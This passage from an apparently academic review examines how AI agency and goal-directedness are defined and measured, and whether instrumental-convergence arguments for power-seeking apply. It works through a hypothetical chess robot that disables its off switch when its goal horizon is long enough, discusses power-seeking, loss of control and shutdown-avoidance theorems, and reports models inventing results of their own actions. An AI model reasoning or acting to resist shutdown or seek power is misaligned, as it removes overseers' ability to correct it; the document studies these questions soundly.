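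The goal of a training process does not determine what the finished policy will do. A controller trained only in cold rooms could get a perfect score and then heat a room that is already hot. An analyst has to look beyond the score to notice this, but the finished controller alone may not show what the next round of training will change.

If Abel and colleagues are right, a claim that an AI system has no goals is incomplete until someone specifies the system's boundary and what counts as a goal. The choice of boundary can hide a danger. In a common reinforcement learning design, an "actor" chooses actions based only on the predictions of a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues point out that an analyst who treats the critic as the only agent would conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world, because the critic aims only to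 predict accurately. If she draws the boundary around both the actor and the critic, she finds that the system is trying to influence the world. It is therefore sensible to try more than one boundary before calling a system harmless.

Barandiaran and colleagues direct attention to the people and organisations that give a machine its goals. This helps decide who is responsible, but it doesn't show that the machine is safe, because a torpedo can sink a ship without norms of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves warn that dismissing language models as simple statistical machines can hide real risks to society. Training may also produce a system that reliably pursues something its developers never wanted and don't know about. This case is awkward for their view because the goal doesn't come from the system's need to sustain itself, and nobody chose it. An analyst who examines only what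 people intended will not find it.

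## Can agency be measured in degrees?

Kenton and colleagues' test classifies a system as either an agent or not an agent. It counts a thermostat together with its designers as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. This is too rigid for anyone who agrees with Dennett that no single improvement turns a regulator into a believer. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, says instead that agency comes in degrees. A thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead, and people choose their goals, revise them and may pursue them for decades. Levine then asks what increases along this scale.

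Some researchers measure agency with a single number. Others think several properties increase separately, and give each system a profile with a score for each.

### How far a goal beats guessing

Orseau and colleagues asked whether a goal explains a system better than a mechanism does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. This measure is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

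A system can pursue a goal well or badly, so the observer needs a model for each level of success. For each level, she uses the maximum entropy policy, which is the most random policy that achieves it. This way, she assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, the policy chooses action a with a probability proportional to e^(βU(a)), where U(a) is the action's expected utility and β measures how strongly the system favours better actions. If β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. If β is negative, worse actions are more likely.

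She then picks the β that fits the system's behaviour best and calculates

score = average of [log₂ p(a) − log₂(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and p(a) is the probability that her model gave to the action the system took. If the system makes many decisions, she uses the same β for all of them and adds up the scores.

Suppose a thermostat controls a room that is always either too cold or too hot. Switching the right way has utility 1 and switching the wrong way has utility 0, so the model gives the right switch a probability of e^β/(e^β + 1). If a faulty thermostat is right 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting β is about 1.39, which makes this probability 0.8. The score is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. A thermostat that is always right scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses by coin flip scores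 0.

If a chess program has 30 legal moves and always finds the single best one, it scores log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, per move. Over 40 such moves it scores 196 bits. But a thermostat that makes one correct on-off decision a minute scores 1,440 bits in a day. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence that a system is pursuing a goal and not acting at random, and a system that makes more decisions provides more evidence. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore say whether the figures are totals or averages per decision.

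### What a high score means

Doubling all the utilities or adding a constant to them does not change the score. This is sensible, because a thermostat does not become more goal-directed when its observer writes 2 instead of 1 for success. Reversing the utilities does not change the score either, so a thermostat wired backwards, which always heats a hot room and never a cold one, still scores 1 bit per decision. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, and say that anyone who dislikes the result can give worse-than-random systems a negative score.

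They also proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. A household thermostat is not goal-directed towards the weather, however often the two match. Rajcic and Søgaard object that in their maze without cheese, 0 is also the highest score any mouse could get, so the measure ranks all mice equally. They are right, but a measure of evidence should do this, because a hungry mouse and a well-fed one may behave alike in an empty maze. A score of 0 doesn't show that neither mouse wants cheese.

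Another theorem implies that if a thermostat affects people's comfort only through the temperature, it is at least as goal-directed towards the temperature as towards comfort, provided the observer considers every possible utility function over each. More generally, a system that is working towards something next week must usually show signs of it tomorrow, so a safety evaluator need not wait for the distant outcome. But a system may be highly goal-directed towards tomorrow's temperature without having any longer-term aim.

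The twitching robot would get a perfect score if twitching could count as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the observer choose which outcomes a goal can be about and exclude the system's own actions. For the same reason, they see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. But an observer who chooses the wrong outcomes can miss a goal. For example, if she considers only the temperature, she won't notice that a heating controller is minimising the gas bill.

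One test of the measure used a simulated agent in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top row. The agent had to get from one top corner to the other while wind sometimes blew it towards the cliff. Its score for its real goal, calculated with natural logarithms over a whole run, was 2.4 when it took a random action 10 per cent of the time, 0.2 at 50 per cent and almost zero at 90 per cent.

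In a second experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but the goal grew from one square to four. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, with a low of 16.8 at three squares, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When the experimenters searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

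A system can score low on this measure and still be very dangerous if destruction is easy. Suppose a system has 30 available actions, 29 of which would wreck a power station, and it always takes one of the 29. For the goal of wrecking the power station, it scores log₂(30/29), or about 0.05 bits per decision, which is about a twentieth of the thermostat's score. The score is low because the measure detects consistent pursuit that would be hard to achieve by chance, and a system choosing at random would wreck the station 29 times out of 30.

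### Five tests for a definition

In their *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (2021), Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman collected people's intuitions about the subject and turned them into five tests. Roughly, a good definition should:

1. say what goals are, without counting every utility function as one;
2. explain why knowing a system's goal helps people to predict and explain what it does;
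3. connect goal-directedness with coping in new situations;
4. account for the idea that goal-directed systems look far ahead;
5. make clear how goal-directedness is related to competence.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness easily passes the test on prediction, since it is a measure of prediction. It only partly specifies what a system's goals are, because the observer has to choose the outcomes. It does worse on new situations. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can get very different scores, for instance if they differ only in their first action and it leads them to different parts of the world. They suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to separate true goals from spurious ones. The measure also does not require a system to look ahead, since a thermostat can get the maximum score by reacting to the present temperature.

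It also mixes goal-directedness with competence. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may try hard to find the cheese and still score low. Levine's stopgap measure of agency, the *time horizon*, depends even more on competence. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an AI system completes about half the time. According to Levine, the time horizon on a set of software tasks had risen from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. That is a large change in what AI systems can do, but it doesn't show how much of their ability they use. A thermostat may keep a room warm for twenty years, but it has no time horizon on these tasks because it can't do any of them.

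### Do language models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

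A score of 0 means that the model does no better than chance, and 1 means that it does as well as it can, even if that is not very well. The denominator is hard to find because nobody can directly observe what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing each ability separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can measure the blocks as often as it likes with an inaccurate ruler:

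1. The experimenters ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors.
2. They simulate 10,000 attempts at the tower. In each, they add errors of this size to the true heights and choose the two blocks that then seem tallest. The average result shows what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully as it did before.
3. They give the model the whole task and compare.

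The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so two random blocks add up to 15 centimetres on average. If the simulation gives an average of 17 centimetres and the model's own towers average 16.5 (both invented figures), its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

In another task, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, given the heights. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers, while 20 per cent of their actions randomly went wrong and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted 20 per cent of the updates. The hardest task combined all this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task and three, four or five blocks.

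Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. Even the two highest scorers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that required measuring, although the difference was too small to be certain. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built worse towers than it could have.

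GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but no better than the other models when it also had to make the plan, so it scored lower for goal-directedness despite its greater building ability. The models ranked in roughly the same order in all four tasks, and in a similar order when the experimenters measured how persistently the models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not nearly to the level its abilities allowed.

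The stable order suggests that the experiment measured something real about these models, but it is less clear what. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly or keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing that aim very well. Everitt and colleagues point this out, and say that their score concerns only the goal in the prompt. The ranking is also weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The tasks all involved blocks, and the experimenters left out models that reason at length before answering because these kept inventing the results of their own actions.

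A working thermostat would probably score 1 on this measure, because its only abilities are to read a temperature and flip a switch, and it fully uses both. It would be more goal-directed than most of the language models but still harmless. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for using unethical or unsafe means to reach a longer-term goal. This is plausible, but a system must also be able to carry out those means, and the measure deliberately factors out ability.

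In a later experiment, Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined behavioural evidence with evidence from inside the model (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on 300 grids. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

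When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal square. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. An observer could say that the model had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or that it had learned from its training text that keys are usually worth having. If she measured only how well the model pursued the goal square, she would count these detours as noise.

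Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's internal numbers and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. But a model can encode the goal's location without having a desire to reach it.

### Profiles instead of a number

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to define agency as something that a system either has or lacks. They listed four properties that go with *increasing* agency, especially in combination:

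- *underspecification*: the system can accomplish a goal without exact instructions on how to do it;
- *directness of impact*: it affects the world without a human in between;
- *goal-directedness*: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- *long-term planning*: it solves problems by making plans and carrying them out step by step.

The following scores for the four test systems are rough judgments on a scale from 0 to 3.

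| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Thermostat | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Chess program | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Language-model agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The thermostat's designers specified exactly when it should switch, but nobody has to approve each switch. The chess program finds its own moves, but they affect only the game. Given a task in one vague sentence, a language-model agent may work through many steps towards a result, though with lapses of the kind that Everitt and colleagues found. The agent's 3 for directness assumes that its commands run automatically. If a person must approve every command, the same model scores only 1 or 0. The stone gets its 3 only if we count falling as an action, which is a reason to apply the list only to algorithmic systems, as Chan and colleagues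 intended.

Other lists overlap with this one but don't match it. Kapoor and colleagues' scale also includes the complexity of the environment. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), uses goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (2025) keeps autonomy and goal complexity but replaces efficacy and generality with adaptability and the complexity of the environment. Miehling and colleagues rank systems by how they generate actions, how they model outcomes and how they adapt. For modeling outcomes, the lowest level is noticing which things occur together, the next is knowing what an action would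 change, and the highest is working out what would have happened otherwise.

Systems can rank differently depending on which list of properties is used. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at level 2 for goal complexity, below ChatGPT-3.5 at level 3, because AlphaGo mainly pursues the single goal of winning. Waymo's self-driving taxi is at level 4, since it must also plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules. A list that included goal-directedness would give AlphaGo a high score on that property because it focuses on one goal.

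### How should the scores be combined?

The scores in the table add up to 3 for the stone, 6 for the thermostat, 7 for the chess program and 10 for the language-model agent. This reasonable-looking order depends on giving every criterion equal weight. If directness of impact counts twice as much as the rest, the thermostat gets 9 and overtakes the chess program, which stays at 7. The stone gets 6, almost as much as a program that can beat any human at chess.

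Multiplying the scores better reflects the idea that the properties matter most in combination. The language-model agent gets 36 and everything else gets 0. But this gives the chess program the same score as the stone, because one missing property makes the whole product 0.

Some comparisons don't require weighting the properties. The thermostat scores at least as high as the stone on every property and higher on one, so it ranks higher under any weighting. The language-model agent and the chess program can't be ranked this way, because the chess program pursues its goal more consistently but scores lower elsewhere. The same method works when only one property changes. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments that keep efficacy, generality and goal complexity fixed, so in its scenarios more autonomy means more agency.

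*Active Inference* (2026) criticises one-dimensional "levels", such as those for self-driving cars, because they suggest that autonomy is a single spectrum. This is a good reason to publish a system's whole profile of properties. A regulator who has to decide which of two systems to inspect first must still weigh the properties, but she can say how she weighed them and check whether slightly different weights would change her decision.

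### Where does an agent begin?

Anyone who has to act on a scale of agency still needs a cutoff. In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used Chan and colleagues' four properties to decide which systems belonged in a public database of AI agents. They left out any system that was not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could hold open-ended conversations and search the web. This and other conditions, such as being available by the end of 2024, left 67 systems. They also allowed exceptions, which they made for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released.

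For their purpose, the exact position of the line probably didn't matter much. They found that only 13 of the 67 systems had a published safety policy, and adding or removing a few borderline systems would not have made this result reassuring. The line would matter more in a law that imposes duties on the makers of agents, because a company just above it would have a strong reason to dispute it. The standard "more agentic than ChatGPT-4o" is also hard to apply once people have forgotten what that product could do.

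A theory can also set a minimum and allow degrees above it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) requires five elements: perception, standing intentions, a sense of what matters in the present situation, constraints on what the system may do, and feedback. A system that completely lacks any one of these is not an agent, however capable it is. If all five are present at least in part, the more fully they are present, the more of an agent the system is.

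An ordinary thermostat falls below this minimum. It perceives and receives feedback, and its setting might count as an intention, but it has no way to weigh what matters at a given moment. Ferreira observes that feedback explains how a system keeps to a target, but not how it chooses between targets or decides whether to act at all.

That is a real difference, but "at least in part" makes the minimum hard to apply. Some heating controllers have a frost setting that overrides the evening schedule when the pipes might freeze. If giving one target priority over another counts as a partial sense of what matters, and a maximum temperature counts as a constraint, such a controller may be an agent. If it doesn't count, Ferreira needs to explain why he gives a game-playing program that trains against itself as an example of an autonomous agent, since only winning could matter to it.

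### Is a thermostat slightly an agent?

A thermostat may be "slightly" an agent, but saying so doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. The word suggests that the thermostat has a little of each feature of agency, when in fact it is as goal-directed as it could be and cannot plan at all. Saying that it chooses correctly between two options and never looks ahead is much more informative. The objection that graded definitions are empty is fair when they produce only a word like "slightly", but not when they describe each feature separately.

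Degrees of agency are more informative when people compare similar systems. If a newer version of a language model uses more of its abilities than the older version did on the same tasks, developers learn something about how the model is changing without having to decide where agency begins.

In an argument about danger, a graded definition turns step 2 into the claim that systems with higher scores are more dangerous. This is false in general for maximum entropy goal-directedness, as the thermostat and the power station show. It may be true for a single property if everything else stays the same. For example, a language-model agent can probably do more harm if nobody checks its commands, but how much more depends on its other properties. Thermostats have always run unchecked, and adding a million more would do little harm.

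## What must a system have besides a goal before the argument for danger applies?

Omohundro said that his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends why a chess robot should resist being turned off. A thermostat does not resist being unplugged, although the same reasoning seems to apply to it. If its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, staying on would serve that goal, because it controls nothing while it is off. The chess robot must therefore have something that the thermostat lacks.

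### From a goal to an off switch

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some things, such as survival, would help an agent to achieve almost any final goal (something it pursues for its own sake), so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this general version of the argument the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in this thesis: that such things would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved (*Goal Realization*), and that a wide range of agents will pursue them (*Goal Pursuit*).

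Goal Realization is true of the thermostat, because the room is more likely to stay warm if the thermostat stays on. Goal Pursuit is false of it. Getting from one claim to the other takes at least five more premises:

1. *Horizon*: the system's goal concerns what happens after the moment when someone might turn it off.
2. *Options*: the system has some available action that would make it harder to turn off, or would gain it power in another way.
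3. *A model of the world*: the system represents the connection between that action and its goal, including the fact that the switch would stop it.
4. *Planning*: the system compares actions by their likely consequences and chooses accordingly.
5. *Price*: nothing else that the system values outweighs what it would gain.

The thermostat fails the first four conditions. It reacts to the present temperature, it can only switch the heating on or off, nothing inside it represents the plug, and it follows its rule without comparing options. Failing any one of these would be enough to keep the argument from applying. An ordinary chess program does better, since it plans to the end of the game, but its model and its options are limited to the board.

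Bostrom's word "intelligent" requires both a model and planning, because he uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) calls the resulting tendencies "drives". Bostrom found this word unhelpful, because nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, although filing taxes keeps people out of trouble whatever their other goals are. People file because they can work out what will happen if they don't. A system that doesn't work out consequences has no such reason to preserve itself, even if surviving would serve its goal.

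How far ahead a system's goal extends can determine what the system does. Suppose a chess robot plays one good game a day, and every morning from tomorrow there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will turn it off for good. It can spend today disabling its off switch, which means missing today's game but guarantees the later ones. If its goal is to play as many good games as possible over five days, counting today, it leaves the switch alone, because that gives an expected 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 4.1 games, compared with 4 if it disables the switch. If the goal covers six days, it disables the switch, because that gives 5 games, compared with an expected 4.7 or so if it leaves the switch alone.

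Suppose the robot also cares about obeying its owners, and that leaving the switch alone is worth two games to it. Disabling the switch is then worthwhile only if the robot cares about at least ten days. The goal of playing good chess is the same in all these cases.

Bostrom qualifies the point about survival by noting that software can copy itself, so an agent may not mind losing one copy. If the chess robot's goal is for good chess to continue, and it knows that an identical program is running in the next room, turning it off does little to set back that goal.

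### What would the system give up for power?

Thorstad thinks people pass too quickly over how much an agent would sacrifice for power. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He adds that the usual argument needs an even stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A robot that disables one switch is not pursuing power to anywhere near that degree.

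Those who expect agents without such scruples usually argue that training may give agents the wrong goals. In one experiment Thorstad describes, a simple program learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a language model is much less likely to make this mistake because it can explain what is wrong with it. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused.

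This is rather weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question about its conduct may differ from what it does over many steps. Arghal and colleagues found that a language model moving through a grid still picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs. But a detour to fetch a key is a very small error, and Thorstad is right that it doesn't show larger errors of the same sort will follow.

Other researchers have tried to prove that seeking power helps achieve most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, offered a formal model because they found the earlier arguments compelling but "primarily philosophical". Thorstad concentrates on a later theorem, in which Alexander Turner and colleagues show that the best policy keeps more options open under most ways of assigning rewards to the states an agent can reach.

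Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and then settle in state A or state B. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three final states. Shutting down is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four. If the agent could choose from nine states after staying on, shutting down would be best in only one in ten of the possible assignments.

Thorstad replies with Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move among them forever but never leave. If there are three dream states besides A and B, a dream state is best in three fifths of the assignments. By the same counting, most agents would choose Dreamland, and people could make them safe by telling them about it. If this seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all the dream states as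 much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what an agent would choose.

The objection is strong against anyone who treats the proportion of reward functions that favor staying on as the probability that a real AI system will resist shutdown, because that probability depends on which goals training tends to produce. The theorem does show that an agent can prefer to stay on without valuing survival for its own sake. But it applies only to agents that choose the best policy for their rewards, which excludes the thermostat.

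In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory and found some support for it. Even if a rational agent's desires are random, it is more likely to make choices that leave less to chance and preserve its present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found a tendency to keep options open, but doubted that disempowering humanity would do this, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

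### The bottle cap

Narrow definitions of "agent" and "optimiser" can be read as attempts to supply the missing premises. One of the best known excludes bottle caps. If an optimiser is anything that makes some outcome more likely than it would otherwise be, a bottle cap is an optimiser with the goal of keeping water in the bottle. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, used this example to show that definitions this loose are too broad.

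*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally among possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap doesn't meet this definition, because the search was done by the people who looked among possible caps and found one that works.

Hubinger and colleagues needed to distinguish an optimiser from a product of optimisation to state their concern about training. Training is itself a search for a program that scores well, and they worried that it might find a program that runs its own search, with a different objective.

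The definition excludes thermostats and includes ordinary chess programs, so a system that meets it satisfies the argument's premise about planning. The system may satisfy hardly any of the other premises. For example, a short program could try every whole number from 1 to 100, keep the one whose square is closest to 2,000, and print 45. This program is an optimiser because it searches among options and represents its objective explicitly, but it is no more dangerous than the bottle cap. It has no model of the world and would gain nothing by continuing to run after it prints its answer.

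Ngo called the definition a promising start but had two objections. First, it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents *explicitly*. Second, the definition groups planners that look far ahead with gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which improves a network's internal numbers one small step at a time.

### A growing tree

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines optimisation without requiring search. It defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way.

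A growing tree qualifies under Flint's definition, because seeds that land in different places grow into trees of much the same form, and a young tree that loses a branch to a storm will usually grow new ones. A room with a working thermostat and boiler also qualifies, as does a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. The capped bottle doesn't qualify, because water poured onto the floor won't go back in. So Flint can exclude Filan's example without looking for an algorithm inside the bottle.

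Some kinds of interference won't stop an optimising system, but the argument for danger depends on which kinds. The thermostat can cope with an open window but not with being unplugged, and the tree can recover from pruning but not from an axe at the root. In Flint's terms, Omohundro claims that the disturbances the chess robot can overcome include people's attempts to turn it off. Calling the robot an optimising system doesn't establish this, because the tree is one too.

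Flint also asked how easily a small change could redirect a system towards a new target. A thermostat's dial makes it easy to redirect, but only to other temperatures. Nobody can redirect an oak to produce roses. A system that someone could redirect to almost any target with one sentence of English would be far more useful than either, and would need far closer supervision.

### A player that never searches

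Because Hubinger and colleagues require a search, their definition also excludes some very effective systems. AlphaGo's policy network, for instance, can beat human players at go without searching ahead, so on a strict reading it is not an optimiser.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe a similar pair of chess players: a neural network that proposes a move at once and a program that searches through a tree of possibilities. They say that the network plans *implicitly*. This view keeps effective players in the same class, but it gives up search as a clear test for planning, because an inspector who finds no search can't conclude that the network doesn't plan.

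There is a reason for the exclusion, though. A system that searches, like Shah's noughts-and-crosses program that works from the rules, can often cope with new situations. So a definition based on search picks out one source of flexibility, but it becomes misleading when someone treats search as the only source. Ngo expected that a general AI system would end up planning with an implicit model even if its developers trained it without one.

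The argument for danger depends less on whether a system searches than on whether it adjusts its choices when a new situation changes their consequences. Kenton and colleagues' experiments test this directly by changing the effects of actions. A network would pass only if it adapted its moves to the new rules, by whatever method.

### Six abilities

Ngo's own account of goal-directed agency lists what the system must be able to do:

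- *Self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A very good model of physics might leave itself out entirely.
- *Planning*: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering system that only ever divides a question into smaller questions considers a narrow range.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only in part, because they also follow rules.
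- *Scale*: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence*: it is united behind the plan it judges best. A person who is torn between two goals is not.
- *Flexibility*: it changes its plans as circumstances change, and does not just repeat a pattern.

All six abilities are matters of degree, and a system can have more of one than another. Ngo thought that a calculator probably has none of them, while a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers round traffic jams. A thermostat has no more of these abilities than a calculator, since it responds to changes in temperature without having a plan that it could revise.

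This definition includes far more of what the argument requires than one based on search alone. Self-awareness means the system's model includes its off switch, planning and consequentialism let the system act on that model, and scale gives it a long time horizon. But the definition leaves out the system's options, which depend on what people have connected it to. It also leaves out how much seeking influence would conflict with the system's goal. Ngo points out that a highly agentic system whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek influence at all.

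Some kinds of danger don't require everything on the list. Ngo imagines a system that trades stocks brilliantly without understanding how its trades affect society. Such a system could gain great power without seeking it. A system that wanted power for its own sake wouldn't need a long chain of reasoning to arrive at that goal.

### Three things at once

Bengio and colleagues add the options that Ngo's list leaves out. They claim that an AI system must have three properties at once to pose the dangers they discuss, which mostly involve people losing control of it.

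According to the argument, most of the risk of losing control of a system goes away if it lacks affordances, goal-directedness or intelligence. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system and the effects it can have through them. A person with locked-in syndrome has none in this sense, however intelligent they are. *Goal-directedness* is preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. *Intelligence* covers knowledge and the ability to learn, remember and reason.

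Their definition of goal-directedness is broad. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts pictures into classes is not goal-directed if it has simply learned to give accurate probabilities, but it is if it artificially gives one class twice the weight of another. By that standard, it would be hard to deny that a thermostat prefers 20 degrees to 12. The definition also requires a persistent state that keeps track of the goal, but the thermostat's dial could count as one. This breadth does no harm here, because they don't infer danger from goal-directedness alone. Their argument doesn't apply to the thermostat because it lacks intelligence and can do so little.

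| System | Optimiser (Hubinger and colleagues) | Optimising system (Flint) | What it lacks of the three properties (Bengio and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | all three |
| Growing tree | no | yes | intelligence |
| Thermostat, boiler and room | no | yes | intelligence, most affordances |
| Chess program | yes | yes, against weaker players | most affordances, broad knowledge |
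| Policy network for go | no | yes, against weaker players | most affordances, broad knowledge |
| Language-model agent | unclear | yes, on tasks it does reliably | none completely |

These classifications are judgments, and some are debatable. But the two game players differ only in the search column and are about equally harmless. The language-model agent differs from both in the last column.

Bengio and colleagues use the claim to defend a proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would estimate the probability of various answers and have no preferences about the world. They also want to limit its affordances, in case it develops a goal anyway. They point out that affordances are easy to underestimate. A system that can only exchange text with its operators can still affect the world through what the operators do next, and internet access gives it most of the affordances of a skilled human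 hacker.

They also describe how someone could undo the design. A user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have another program act on the answers, and feed the results back in. The Scientist AI would still only answer questions, but the combined system would have all three properties.

### Does the argument change senses halfway through?

In a list of gaps in the case for AI risk, Grace objected to how people use "goal-directed". Proponents argue that AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because companies want systems that achieve objectives. They then argue that goal-directed systems with slightly wrong goals will try to control everything, because control over resources helps with most goals. Grace argues that companies may want systems that are goal-directed in a weak sense, but that the danger follows only if the systems are goal-directed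 in a strong sense.

In the strong sense, being goal-directed means maximising a utility function. Grace says no physical system can fully do this, because the calculations are too hard, so she calls every real goal-directed system a *pseudo-agent*. Her spectrum of pseudo-agents starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat that also controls the windows is further along. A system much further along takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 Celsius), so it pays for research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire.

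She thinks that many useful systems could stay near the modest end. A household robot that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", might tidy the house reliably without looking for strange new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing would push it to become more consistent. Many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. And if maximisers are as destructive as the argument claims, customers have a good reason not to buy them.

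Grace had argued earlier that an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to repair them. Here she adds that a repair can fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Bananas, oranges and pears are now all equal, but the agent still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

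One reader replied that the reflex robot would fail as soon as somebody stood in the hallway, and that designers are under pressure to build systems that can handle surprises. Ngo makes the related economic point that the broader the task, the more valuable it is for a system to work out for itself how to do it. Both points give a reason to expect systems much more capable than the thermostat, but not systems that would build the mining empire.

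Carlsmith draws a distinction that bears on the charge, though he was discussing whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. In *clean* goal-directedness, a system's goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it. The *messy* kind is made of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, as when someone doesn't want a biscuit until she walks past the jar. He observes that messy systems, such as humans, can still seek power. Grace largely agrees about humans, who may not be very far along her spectrum but whom she already finds alarming.

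So a defender of the argument must show that AI systems will be sufficiently goal-directed, but not that they will be maximisers. Evidence that a system does its task well may not show this. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. It adapts to many situations in the game but is brittle in other ways. It would have to be much more goal-directed than it is to play well *because* doing so would bring it power after training.

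Even a system that meets every condition may be manageable. Grace points to corporations, which do things far beyond any individual's ability, pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, and seek power. They cause problems, but people have mostly kept those problems within bounds. One reader thought this her weakest argument, because corporations consist of people who can refuse to do something objectionable or tell a journalist about it, whereas copies of one AI system might work together without either check. The disagreement is now about how well AI systems will be able to coordinate and how many people will be able to stop them, rather than about the word "goal".

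### Uranium and mules

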